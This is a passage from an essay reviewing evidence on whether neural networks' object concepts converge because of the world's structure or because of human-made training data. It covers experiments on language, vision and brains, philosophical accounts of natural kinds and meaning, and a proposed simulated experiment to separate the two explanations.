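The results changed when each model learned two tasks. Every comparison between two-task models gave a CKA above 0.84. Even models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another trained on "inside" and perimeter, averaged about 0.85. Adding a third task made little further difference in the later layers. Huh and colleagues' argument about many tasks predicts this pattern.

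Better performance doesn't explain the agreement, because the single-task models were also accurate. More varied training data might explain part of it, because the two-task models saw twice as many different examples, although all the models trained on the same total number.

Learning several tasks also made the map more prominent. In a model trained on all seven, the cities formed a recognisable world map along the directions in which their representations varied most. No model learned crossing when trained on it alone, but adding any other task made it learnable, perhaps because the other task helped the model build the map.

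### Why error-free tasks favour the world explanation

The answers in Park's data all come from the same coordinates and are correct apart from rounding. Nobody leaves out the obvious or keeps only the picturesque combinations, as people did with the cows in pastures. Models trained on two different tasks share only the map, the text format and the network design, so if they agree, the map is by far the most likely reason.

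Photographs and captions may also agree because people bring the same habits to both. Suppose Park had moved every African city 1,000 kilometres north before computing the answers. The seven tasks would still have been consistent with one another, and the models would probably have agreed just as well, but on a false map. Park could rule out a false map by checking the representations against the true coordinates, but no such check is possible for cups and mugs.

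The choice of tasks also makes agreement more likely, because all seven are about position. Cities differ in language and climate too. A model trained on questions about language might place Casablanca near Cairo, although Casablanca is much closer to Lisbon on the map. Both arrangements would reflect real facts, and whoever chose the questions would determine which one the model learned.

Park claims only partial support for the Platonic hypothesis, because the experiment used small models, one architecture and one modality. The experiment shows that models can recover a shared structure from different kinds of data when the data are accurate and the tasks depend on that structure. It doesn't show how often ordinary images and text meet those conditions.

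### Adding new cities to the map

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. All the old answers remained correct. Each of the first runs used questions about Atlantis from a single task.

After learning about the new cities of Atlantis through angles, the model could also use them in the other tasks, but after learning about them through distances, it could use them only to answer questions about distance. Combining distance with another task could even leave the model worse at using the new cities than if it had learned about them through the better of the two tasks alone.

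To find out where the model had placed Atlantis, Park fitted a formula that predicted the old cities' coordinates from their representations, then applied it to the new cities. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the tasks included distance. A model trained with Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

The model stored the new cities apart from its map even though the distances were accurate. Accurate data are therefore not always enough for a model to fit something new into its existing structure. If large models behave similarly, what they learn about a new kind of object could depend on which questions people use to introduce it. Park did not find the cause, and a model with about four times as many internal values had the same problem. Tasks that produced unusual arrangements when learned alone also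 tended to be worse for introducing new cities, but Park describes this link as a correlation.

### The same world in nine languages

Human languages provide a rougher version of the same test. People who write in English, Hindi and Chinese describe largely the same physical world, but with different words and category boundaries. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models, each trained on text in a single language. The models had the same design but separate vocabularies and training texts. English made up at most 0.1% of the text in the non-English collections.

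The researchers gave two models translations of the same sentences and measured the similarity between their representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). As a baseline, they shuffled the sentences so that none was paired with its translation. They did the same for corresponding words in the translations, and for sentences in five larger models from different research groups.

| What they compared | Translations | Shuffled |
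|---|---|---|
| Sentences, nine matched models | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Words, nine matched models | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Sentences, five larger models | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Agreement between the nine models was well above the baseline for every pair of languages, and it increased as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. But agreement was much lower on words than on sentences, and words are closer to object concepts.

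Shuffling may also remove some similarities unrelated to meaning. A long sentence usually has a long translation, and numerals or names may look the same in both languages. Untrained models would therefore be a useful second baseline.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model could use what another had learned. For each pair of languages, they found a rotation that turned one model's representations into the other's. They then rotated the English model's representation of a country and substituted it for a German model's representation of a different country while the German model completed a sentence about a capital city. In 85% of cases, this made the capital of the first country a more likely answer. Substituting random numbers did so about half the time, and substituting the German model's own representation of the first country did so 98% of the time.

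These results make it less likely that language models agree only because they learned from the same files, which is one version of the data explanation. Shang and colleagues could not rule this out for most of their language models. But besides sharing a physical world, people who write in different languages have similar bodies and needs, and they read translations of some of the same books and news. Zhou and colleagues attribute the agreement to the structure of language and the world it describes, which is compatible with either explanation.

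The differences between languages fit the data explanation better. English and German models had a CKA of 0.82, compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, the more two languages differed in grammar, the less similar their models were (a correlation of −0.64). Grammar may not be the cause, since speakers of related languages often live near each other and write about the same places.

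Agreement was higher still within a language. When Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on 1,000 megabytes of text with others trained on 100 megabytes, each model was substantially more similar to the one for its own language than to any other. We would expect this if a model's concepts depend partly on how people describe the world. But two English models also receive the same test sentences, while an English model and a Chinese one receive translations. Some of the extra agreement could come from the identical input, and some from overlap between the larger and smaller training sets.

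### The same training data in a different order

Two networks can also differ because they learned the same things in a different order. Mutlu (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical internal values. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then received the same final training on all ten digits.

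In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached more than 97% accuracy and were no more than 0.2 percentage points apart. Their representations still differed, with an average CKA of about 0.86, and the networks gave different answers for about 3% of the test images. In a separate run of five pairs, the difference remained after 50,000 steps of shared training, five times as many as in the main experiment.

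The two networks in a pair had learned similar amounts about the digits. They did about equally well when Mutlu trained new classifiers on their representations, with 500 labelled examples of each digit. The difference between the networks didn't depend on learning separate sets of digits, because it appeared again when both learned all ten digits but one saw them upright first and the other saw them turned on their side first.

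This counts against a strict version of convergence in which the final data and objective determine a single representation. It is weaker evidence that the order in which the networks learned the digits matters, because networks that learn the digits in the same order but see the individual examples in a different sequence may also end up different. We would need to know by how much. A CKA of 0.86 also indicates considerable agreement. Huh and colleagues expect convergence mainly in large networks that learn many tasks, and these networks were small and learned only one.

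### Comparing models that already exist

Training large models from scratch is expensive, so most researchers compare models that others have already trained. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared image networks available at the time. Like Mahner and colleagues, they derived each network's odd-one-out choices from its representations of THINGS photographs, then checked how often those choices matched people's.

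The design and size of a network made almost no difference to how often it agreed with people. Networks of different designs scored about the same when trained with the same objective, but scores varied considerably between training objectives, even for networks of the same design. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted agreement either (a correlation of 0.10).

Training data mattered more. The researchers fitted a linear transformation that brought each network's representations closer to human choices, and tested it on new objects. With this transformation, networks trained on captioned images or on a very large labelled collection agreed with people 60% to 61.5% of the time, more than networks trained on ImageNet did and against a noise ceiling of 67.2%. More data of the same kind did not seem to help much, since captioned collections of 400 million and 6.6 billion images gave similar results.

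The EcoSet collection was designed to produce more human-like networks than ImageNet does, but networks trained on it agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did.

The captioned models differed from the ImageNet models in their captions, their pictures, the number of pictures and the training objective, and any of these could explain why their concepts seemed more human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that using existing models is a limitation, and they compared smaller groups of closely matched networks where they could.

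*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) examined a later set of 64 image models, in which the problem is clear. The table lists the kinds of training found among the models for each of three groups of training images.

| Training images | Category labels | Images alone | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | Yes | Yes | No |
| ImageNet-21k | Yes | No | No |
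| Largest collections | No | No | Yes |

Every model trained on the largest collections had learned from captions, and no model had learned from ImageNet with captions. Because the captions and pictures always changed together, no statistical method can separate their effects. Researchers can separate them by training new networks on the same pictures with different labels, as Mehta and Bonner did.

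Ciernik and colleagues tested whether two models that represent one set of pictures similarly also do so for another. They used CKA to measure the similarity between models on 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday objects to medical images. Pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on others, with an average correlation of 0.76. This consistency depended mostly on the training objective. It was highest between models trained on images alone and lowest between label-trained and caption-trained models.

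They suggest this may be because models trained with labels or captions specialise in the categories that people named, so their similarities carry over less well to pictures of other things. This would support the data explanation, but the models trained on images alone also had more varied training tasks, which might explain their consistency instead.

The similarity between models also depended heavily on the test pictures. On datasets with a narrow subject, such as flowers, models that performed equally well tended to have similar representations, and no two accurate models were very different. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were accurate but dissimilar. Huh and colleagues' prediction that capable models become alike may therefore hold for only some subjects.

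### When the measure is a human brain

Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared 224 models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024), matching them on other properties where possible. Differences in the training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well a model predicted people's brain responses to pictures, while differences in design and objective hardly affected it.

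This doesn't contradict Ciernik and colleagues, who asked whether similarities between models carry over to new pictures. But whether the data or the objective matters more is hard to answer in general, because it depends on what researchers measure.

Conwell and colleagues also found that models with clearly different representations predicted brain activity about equally well. They suggest that the standard methods of linking models to brains may be too flexible. Fitted weights can make up for differences between models, as in Du and colleagues' comparison with the brain.

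Language models provide a reason to take this warning seriously. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) describes recent findings that caption representations from models trained only on text predict responses in high-level visual areas as accurately as image-model representations do. Either the two kinds of model share the information relevant to these brain areas, or the fitted weights hide the differences between the models.

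The shared part may be small. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for dimensions that recur in image networks with different designs, tasks and training data. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Koepke and colleagues likewise found that image and text models agree most on their few strongest directions. Either the world or human-made training data could explain both findings.

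*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) describes a family of networks with the same design, pictures and training method but different tasks, which allows a fair comparison of tasks. The researchers also compared these networks with others trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks were better at predicting activity in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system, but the pictures may not be the only reason, because some of these networks had also learned with different methods.

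In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied the training images directly. They trained three copies of the same DINOv3 network from scratch, with the same objective and amount of training. One learned from 10 million ordinary photographs, another from 10 million satellite images and the third from 10 million microscope images of cells. They then tried to use each network to predict the brain activity of people looking at everyday scenes and objects.

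Training on each of the three kinds of picture made the network better at predicting brain activity. This gives some support to the world explanation, since images of cells and of land seen from above contain none of the usual views of cups and chairs. But the network trained on ordinary photographs did best, both for early visual areas and for areas at the front of the brain. Raugel and colleagues suggest that it did best because ordinary photographs resemble what human eyes see.

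Network size also had an effect in their study, though a modest one, unlike in the 2022 odd-one-out comparison. Among networks trained on 1.7 billion ordinary photographs, the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.096 for the smallest and 0.107 for one with about fifty times as many parameters.

Because only the pictures differed between the three matched networks, the experiment shows that the type of picture caused the difference in their scores. It doesn't show whether the photographers' choices were responsible, because ordinary photographs differ from satellite images in what they show and from how far away, as well as in who decided to take and keep them. The comparison therefore changes both the part of the world the network learns about and the way people recorded it. The brain recordings also came from people looking at ordinary pictures, which gave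 the network trained on such pictures an advantage.

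## Do human categories themselves follow the world?

Captions, labels and the choice of photographs all affect models' concepts, but this counts against the world explanation only if people could easily have chosen differently. Suppose people everywhere would group robins with sparrows, and cups with glasses, because of what those things are like. A defender of the world explanation could accept that models copy human categories and add that those categories reflect the world.

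### Why people say "chair" and not "furniture"

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) makes the classic case that human categories follow the world. Rosch and colleagues argued that attributes don't combine at random, so it was unreasonable to treat the way people divide up the world as arbitrary, as many psychologists and anthropologists did at the time. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely than creatures with fur to have wings, and things that look like chairs are more likely than things that look like cats to be good to sit on.

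Such regularities still allow an object to be categorized at several levels, since a kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture. Rosch and colleagues argued that one of these levels is basic, and defined it using *cue validity*, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. A category's total cue validity is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members share.

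A hypothetical shop has four kitchen chairs, four living-room chairs and four tables. All the furniture has legs, every chair also has a seat and a back, and only the living-room chairs have cushions.

| Category | Legs | Seat | Back | Cushion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Chair | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | – | 2.67 |
| Living-room chair | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.33 |
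| Kitchen chair | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.33 |

"Chair" is a more useful category than "furniture" or either of the two narrower kinds of chair, because pieces of furniture have too little in common and the narrower kinds share most of their attributes with each other.

To test the idea, Rosch and colleagues had 200 students list the attributes of things at three levels, and seven judges then corrected the lists. The table shows how many attributes remained. The numbers for the two lower levels are averages over several objects.

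| Example | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Tree, maple, silver maple | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For human-made objects, most of the attributes appear at the middle level, though vehicles also gain a fair number below it. For trees and birds, most already appear at the top level. When other students named pictures, they used the basic-level name more than 98% of the time, even when a broader word would have distinguished the pictures.

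These attributes came from people, so the lists could reflect what people know rather than what the objects are like. Two more participants listed attributes with the objects and pictures in front of them and produced almost the same lists, so the results probably don't depend on how people remember words. Rosch and colleagues also measured how much the outlines of objects overlap, and the basic level was again the broadest level at which members of a category looked much alike.

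Which attributes count still depends on who is looking. An upholsterer in the imaginary shop might also notice springs and stuffing, which only the living-room chairs have, and this would raise the total for "living-room chair" to 4.33, well above the total for "chair". One participant in the real study, a former airplane mechanic, could list many more attributes of airplanes than the students could, and pictured airplanes from below, with their engines. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts distinguish narrow categories in their own field as readily as basic ones, and use the narrow names just as often.

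Rosch and colleagues concluded that people can ignore or exaggerate the correlations in the world, but can't add ones that aren't there. This strongly constrains someone looking at cows but constrains a training set much less, because choosing which photographs to keep can create a correlation in the data that the world lacks, as with the cows in pastures. So even if human categories follow the world closely, the photographs that people keep may not.

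### Oaks, maples and the cassowary

Folk biology, the study of how ordinary people classify plants and animals, offers a check on human categories that furniture does not, because biologists classify the same organisms by other methods. Rosch and colleagues report that the anthropologist Brent Berlin had gathered considerable evidence about plant names in different languages. He argued that the first plant names to develop usually refer to a genus, such as oak or maple, which is also a group in scientific botany. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, likewise cite regularities across languages as evidence that categories are not mere convention. If people who have had no contact with botanists name the same groups that botanists do, the likely reason is the plants themselves.

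The American students didn't fit this pattern, since their basic level was "tree", not "maple". Rosch and colleagues thought city life was probably the reason. English has many single words for kinds of tree, fish and bird, which suggests its speakers once paid closer attention to them. If so, the basic level moved because people's knowledge changed, even though the trees didn't.

Across all their North American varieties, oaks and maples overlap in the shape of the tree, the leaf and the seed. Berlin argued that people in any one place still see a clear gap, because they meet only a few of these varieties. That is a fair defence of folk biology, but it means that a sharp boundary can depend on a local sample. A model trained on photographs of trees from everywhere has a different sample from any villager's, and may separate the two less sharply.

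Folk categories also sometimes differ from scientific ones. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer asked in 1967 why the Karam of the New Guinea Highlands do not count the cassowary as a bird. The cassowary is huge and cannot fly, so its appearance could be part of the answer. Rosch and colleagues expected very untypical members of a category to form categories of their own. But Bulmer gave weight to the animal's special place in Karam thought, which a photograph would not show.

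### What monkeys, smells and captions add

Monkeys don't have human language, so any grouping of objects that they share with people can't come from it. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Cichy and colleagues that used the same 92 pictures of objects with both species. The researchers recorded magnetic signals from human brains and the activity of single cells in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. For each species, they tabulated how differently the brain responded to each pair of pictures, then compared the two tables. The tables correlated between roughly 66 and 141 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

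This favours the world explanation, with two reservations. First, the human signals most resembled early visual areas at about 101 milliseconds, inside the same window, so simple visual properties may account for some of the match. Second, macaques are our relatives, with similar eyes and hands, and two species that inherited the same visual system could agree about objects even if a very different animal would not.

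Smell allows a more direct comparison with the physical world, because chemists can describe a molecule without sniffing it. Kumar and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp also discuss, found that people tended to describe chemically similar molecules with similar words, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only chemical properties could predict the descriptions with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The words people use for smells therefore follow chemistry to a fair degree, though far from completely.

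The newest evidence comes from *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026), in which 63 people arranged 100 photographs of scenes on a screen, placing similar scenes close together, and did the same with captions of those scenes. Averaged across participants, the two arrangements correlated at 0.78. They already agreed in the first session, before participants had seen both versions. In eight other people who looked at the photographs, the caption arrangements predicted brain activity almost as well as the photograph arrangements did (peak correlations of 0.353 and 0.363).

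Captions thus preserve much of what people find similar in a scene, which makes it less likely that writing badly distorts the structure. But the high figure depends on averaging. The typical correlation between one person's arrangement of the pictures and another's arrangement of the captions was only 0.16. Simkova and colleagues conclude that concepts reflect stable relations in the external world. This goes further than their data, because the study compares people only with other people. Human choices had also already shaped both the photographs and the captions, and each caption combined the words that five annotators had used most.

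### The same containers under different names

Speakers of different languages can sort the same objects into different named categories, which suggests that categories don't simply follow the world. In 1999, Malt, Sloman and colleagues tested speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish with 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were similar, but grouped them by name quite differently.

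People can agree on how containers are ordered from narrowest to widest, and on the distances between them, yet still divide them into categories at different points or into more categories. Seats are also divided differently across languages. English speakers distinguish a chair for one person from a sofa for several, while Chinese speakers distinguish hard seats from upholstered ones, so an armchair is grouped with chairs in English and with sofas in Chinese.

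Most tests of convergence compare similarities, and the container results suggest that similarities could follow the objects fairly closely while the boundaries between categories follow the language. Even the agreement on similarity may partly reflect custom, since people in all three countries buy much the same kinds of packaged goods and open them in the same ways.

A larger comparison, *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020), found more variation. It covered 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word vectors computed from each language's Wikipedia. For each pair of languages, the researchers took a word's closest neighbours in one language and translated them. They then correlated the word's similarities to its neighbours with its translation's similarities to the translated neighbours, repeated this in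 the other direction, and averaged the two results. In English, for example, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51), but the French "beau" is much less similar to their translations (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20).

| Meaning | Alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Water | 0.28 |
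| Feather | 0.12 |
| Branch | 0.12 |

English vectors from two different collections of text aligned at 0.53 on average, so 0.37 for "dog" is quite high. But words for natural things as a group did not align unusually well, and concrete meanings aligned no better than abstract ones. Languages aligned better when their speakers had more similar cultures, judged by 92 customs and other traits unrelated to language. This remained true after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and shared linguistic history.

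These results challenge the idea that words label ready-made divisions in nature more than the idea that people perceive the same objects. Birds everywhere have both feathers and wings, yet "feather" has one of the lowest scores, presumably because the measure tracks what people write about feathers, which could be pillows in one language and hats in another. The measure is also rough, correlating at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how well 201 pairs of Dutch and English words translated.

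*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023) found instead that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones across 35 languages, as we would expect if categories follow the world. But concrete meanings still varied with geographical, environmental and cultural distance. A word's relations to other words in its domain were also more similar across languages than its relations to words in other domains. Whichever result on concreteness is right, a model that learns from text in one language learns partly from the history of that language's speakers.

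Some categories could hardly follow the physical world, because use or custom defines them. A plant becomes a weed by growing where somebody doesn't want it. Rosch and colleagues give the example of a cheque, which is physically a rectangle of paper. Its function has nothing to do with how people handle it. A mug full of pens is perhaps a pen holder, whatever its maker intended.

### Better for animals than for cups?

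The argument that human categories follow the world looks stronger for animals than for things people make. Birds share feathers, wings and beaks because they inherited them, and nothing alive today is halfway between a sparrow and a squirrel. But a potter can make any shape between a cup and a bowl. If shops sell few of those shapes, it is because of what people like to drink and eat from.

Physical constraints keep artefact categories from being arbitrary. In every country, a cup has to hold liquid, often hot, and fit in a hand. Once people have made millions of cups, the grouping is also a fact about the world that a camera can record. But that fact depended on human habits before anyone took a picture, and people with different habits would have made different objects to photograph. Dogs are an intermediate case, because people bred terriers for their own purposes, but terriers are dogs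 because of their ancestry.

If the argument holds for models, changing the language of the captions should hardly affect the boundary between birds and mammals but should shift the one between chairs and sofas. Similarities among containers should stay fairly stable even where the names change. Models trained on data from different cultures should also agree more about wild animals than about household goods. Thompson and colleagues' results give no clear support for this last prediction, though their study measured which words occur together, not how models represent pictures.

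Natural boundaries are not necessarily easy to learn. Species differ whether or not anyone sorts their pictures, but Siméoni and colleagues' network distinguished them much better when people had influenced the selection of its training images. Learning a natural boundary also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the concept is accurate. A model could separate cows from horses exactly as zoologists do and still include pasture in its concept of a cow.

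### Are there joints in nature?

The world explanation rests on the old idea that nature has joints, or natural divisions that a good classification will follow. *An Ontology of Representations*, a forum post, traces this idea through several recent theories, including the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. On this view, any capable intelligence that has to predict the world will eventually find the same joints. Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for the groups these joints divide, and they disagree about what makes a kind natural.

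The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some cause keeps together, and that no single property is essential. A penguin can't fly, but it has most of the other properties of birds because of common descent. Boyd's account fits Rosch's observation that feathers and wings tend to occur together. If a cause keeps these properties together, we also have a reason to expect the next feathered creature to have wings.

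Boyd's account fits the world explanation, but a model that learns only from co-occurrence has no direct access to what causes features to occur together. Feathers and wings cluster in photographs because of ancestry, while cows and pastures cluster in the invented record of picturesque scenes because of photographers' preferences. Both clusters are stable and help predict the next photograph in the collection. To tell them apart, a model would need data in which the photographers' preferences vary and the animals do not.

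John Dupré, another philosopher, accepts that kinds are real but denies that there is one correct set of them. When he wrote, botanists placed onions and garlic in the lily family. Gardeners and cooks have good reasons to classify them differently, based on real properties such as flavour. All these classifications fit the world, and people choose among them according to their purposes.

A defender of convergence can welcome this, because a large enough model could represent ancestry, flavour and flower shape all at once and leave each user to pick out the properties that matter. Park's models did something similar with their map of cities, which several tasks each used in a different way. But a similarity table contains only one number for each pair of objects. Whether garlic comes out closer to a lily or to a chilli depends on how the model weights ancestry against flavour, and if Dupré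 is right, those weights come from the training data and objective rather than from the world.

### What is a shared representation about?

Landau and Keren argue that even if two models share a representation, this would not establish what the representation is about. Their example of a state that responds both to dogs and to badly lit horses comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem.

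The same puzzle arises if a network state that activates for cups also activates for a small vase whose flowers are out of view. Activating for the vase is a mistake if the state means "cup", but not if it means "cup or small vase without visible flowers".

Information about a cup reaches the network through light, a camera, an image file and often a caption. The network's internal state correlates with each of these as well as with the cup, so what it represents is also ambiguous. It could represent cups, a certain pattern of pixels, or whatever people tend to call a cup, and only the first would support the world explanation.

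Teleosemantic theories tie meaning to function. A frog's brain state means, roughly, "fly" because states of that kind helped frogs catch flies, so the state is in error when a pellet triggers it. Neural networks have no evolutionary history. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises a similar problem, since it imagines that lightning in a swamp accidentally creates an exact copy of a person and asks whether the copy's thoughts mean anything. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer that meaning can develop through learning, as a system interacts with its surroundings and settles on what works. They also stress how the rest of the system uses an internal state.

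This has a consequence for object concepts that they do not draw. Training determines what counts as success, and for a model such as CLIP, success means matching an image to the caption a person wrote. If people regularly captioned small vases "cup", an internal state that treated those vases as cups would help the model succeed. A network trained to predict the next frame of a video makes an error if it predicts that coffee will stay in a cup that tips over. On a functional theory, then, there is a better case that the second network represents cups, while the first may represent what people call cups.

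Convergent realists, who think that successful science gradually uncovers the world's structure, reply that the pattern of relations between states must match relations in the world, but not every state needs a definite meaning. They argue that such a match best explains continued success on new problems. For example, features that networks learned from ordinary photographs could organise galaxies by mass, which would be surprising if the features had captured only photographers' habits.

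That argument is reasonable where there is success to explain, but agreement alone isn't success. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out in 1981 that many successful theories later turned out to be wrong about what exists, including the theory that light travels through an ether. Edamadaka and colleagues' models of matter are a smaller reason for caution, since they agreed with one another on unfamiliar molecules while nearly all of them performed badly. Gröger and colleagues corrected for accidental agreement. Landau and Keren take this as a practical instance of their worry, but it is a separate problem, because two networks could agree far beyond chance about the cup and the vase and the disjunction would remain.

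### Agreement on a way of life

*Reality and Practice* accepts that models converge but rejects the Platonic explanation. The mathematics behind the hypothesis concerns only similarities and how often things occur together, and it does not require ideal objects behind the appearances. The paper instead draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later view that a word's meaning lies in how people use it.

On this reading, categories are useful summaries held together by family resemblance. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) explains the term as a network of partial overlaps, with no feature common to every member. A mug and a teacup both have handles, and a teacup and a paper cup both hold tea, though a paper cup has no handle. Pictures and words match because people photograph and talk about the same activities, within the limits that physics sets. The structure they share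 then reflects human practice at a particular time, and that practice keeps changing. For example, a telephone was once associated with other things in the hall, such as a lamp or an umbrella stand, and is now more closely associated with a camera.

A realist can reply that family resemblance is compatible with structure in the world. In an earlier study, Rosch and Mervis proposed that categories form along family resemblances because those resemblances follow the way attributes cluster in the environment. Twenty members of a category such as furniture shared almost no attributes, but the five most typical members shared many. The realist can also ask how much the physical limits determine the categories. If people would still have to group together things that spill even after changing their practices completely, those practices would only transmit the world's structure to the data.

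That seems right for spilling but not for telephones, since people changed the telephone itself as well as how they used it. The relational reading is most convincing for things whose purpose depends on what people do with them. It is least convincing for the models of atoms and crystals, which recovered physical quantities without learning from anything people say about crystals, though physicists had still chosen the approximations and the materials.

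### Many speakers, one record

A third proposal treats language as a kind of instrument for observing the world. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose that a model that has only read text can know so much about physical things because society has observed them.

1. Each person learns an internal model of the world from their own senses and actions.
2. People talk, and settle on words that work for speakers who have seen different things. Someone who sees a cup from the handle side and someone who sees it from behind need a word that serves both.
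3. The sentences that people write down are samples from this shared description.
4. A language model learns to predict the sentences, and in doing so rebuilds the relations between the concepts that produced them.

Computer simulations support the second step. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) notes that communication can give simulated agents shared names for objects and help them learn categories. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory as a whole has little direct evidence.

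They also use it to explain why image and text models agree. Language already encodes what many people observed, so a model trained on language should resemble one trained on direct observations, without any need for a Platonic ideal. But most of the image models in these studies aren't trained on direct observations either, because they learn from photographs that people took.

Taniguchi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model's structure must mirror the human one, because language is the only link between human minds and the model. This doesn't follow, because language can leave out information. If two communities pictured bananas in different colours but neither mentioned the colour, their texts could be identical and no model could recover the difference. Taniguchi and colleagues admit that their theory does not fully cover such habits of conversation, which are where Kamath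 and colleagues found captions to be most incomplete.

Convergent realists can accept most of this proposal. Science also pools the observations of many people with different viewpoints, and pooling removes errors that only some of them make, but not limitations that all speakers share. No human community describes flowers by their ultraviolet markings, which bees can see. Similarly, Rosch and colleagues noted that a dog's world must include smells that people cannot detect. Pooling also seems to work better for some subjects than for others. In Thompson and colleagues' comparison, words for numbers and relatives had the most similar meanings across societies, while words for feathers and branches had much less similar ones.

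## What experiment would separate the two explanations?

Finding more models that agree can't show whether their object concepts reflect the world or human-made data, because the properties of objects and people's choices about them nearly always vary together in training data. Cups and bowls are both hollow, but people also keep them in the same cupboards and mention them in the same recipes. A model that places them close together could be reflecting their shape or how people store and write about them, and a second model that does the same doesn't show which.

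*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models but leaves open whether their agreement came from shared training data or a more general structure. Shang and colleagues concluded that their 44 models share a reality, but they took the relationships between concepts, such as that between dogs and mammals, from WordNet, which people wrote.

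Simulated worlds can separate the two explanations only if researchers compare models with the world itself, not just with one another. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze. Each network took its input from a different image model. The networks that used SigLIP or MAE generally became more like the most reliable planner during training, while the one that used ResNet, an older design, remained dissimilar. Li and colleagues measured similarity to that planner rather than to the simulator's exact record of where everything was.

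### Two worlds and two ways of recording them

A decisive experiment would vary the world and the human choices behind the training data independently. The following design is a proposal, not a published study, and its numbers are predictions.

1. Build two simulated worlds with the same objects. Each object is deep or flat and red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. In the shape world, deep objects break when they fall and flat ones bounce. In the colour world, red objects break and blue ones bounce.
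2. Record each world under two policies. Under the shape policy, simulated photographers keep every scene in which objects of the same shape stand together and half of the other scenes, and the captions name objects by shape. The colour policy does the same for colour. Every kind of scene still appears in all four datasets.
3. Train the same network on each dataset, with the same number of video clips. The network has to predict both the next frame and the caption.
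4. Test each network on pictures of objects standing still. For each object, check whether the network's representation is closer to that of an object with only the same shape or one with only the same colour. The score is the share of matches by shape minus the share by colour, so it runs from +1 (always shape) to −1 (always colour).

The simulator assigned the shapes and colours, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's categories.

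| What determines breaking | What people record and name | World explanation | Data explanation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Shape | Colour | +1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Colour | Shape | −1 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Colour | Colour | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The mixture is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.3 on the world and 0.7 on human choices. Researchers could recover these weights from the scores. The average score is +0.3 in the shape world and −0.3 in the colour world, and half the difference between these averages is the world's weight, 0.3.

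Both explanations predict the same result when people record and name the property that determines breaking. Real training data probably come mostly from such cases, since people have good reason to notice and name whatever helps them predict that a thing will break. The explanations' predictions differ only for the cases in the two middle rows, which are hard to find outside a simulator.

The network's design could also affect the result. A score of −0.5 in all four cases would suggest that the network favours colour regardless of its training, perhaps because colour is easy to read from pixels. Testing untrained networks would help to detect this. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) requires anyone who says that a network has learned a model of the world to check that the finding isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

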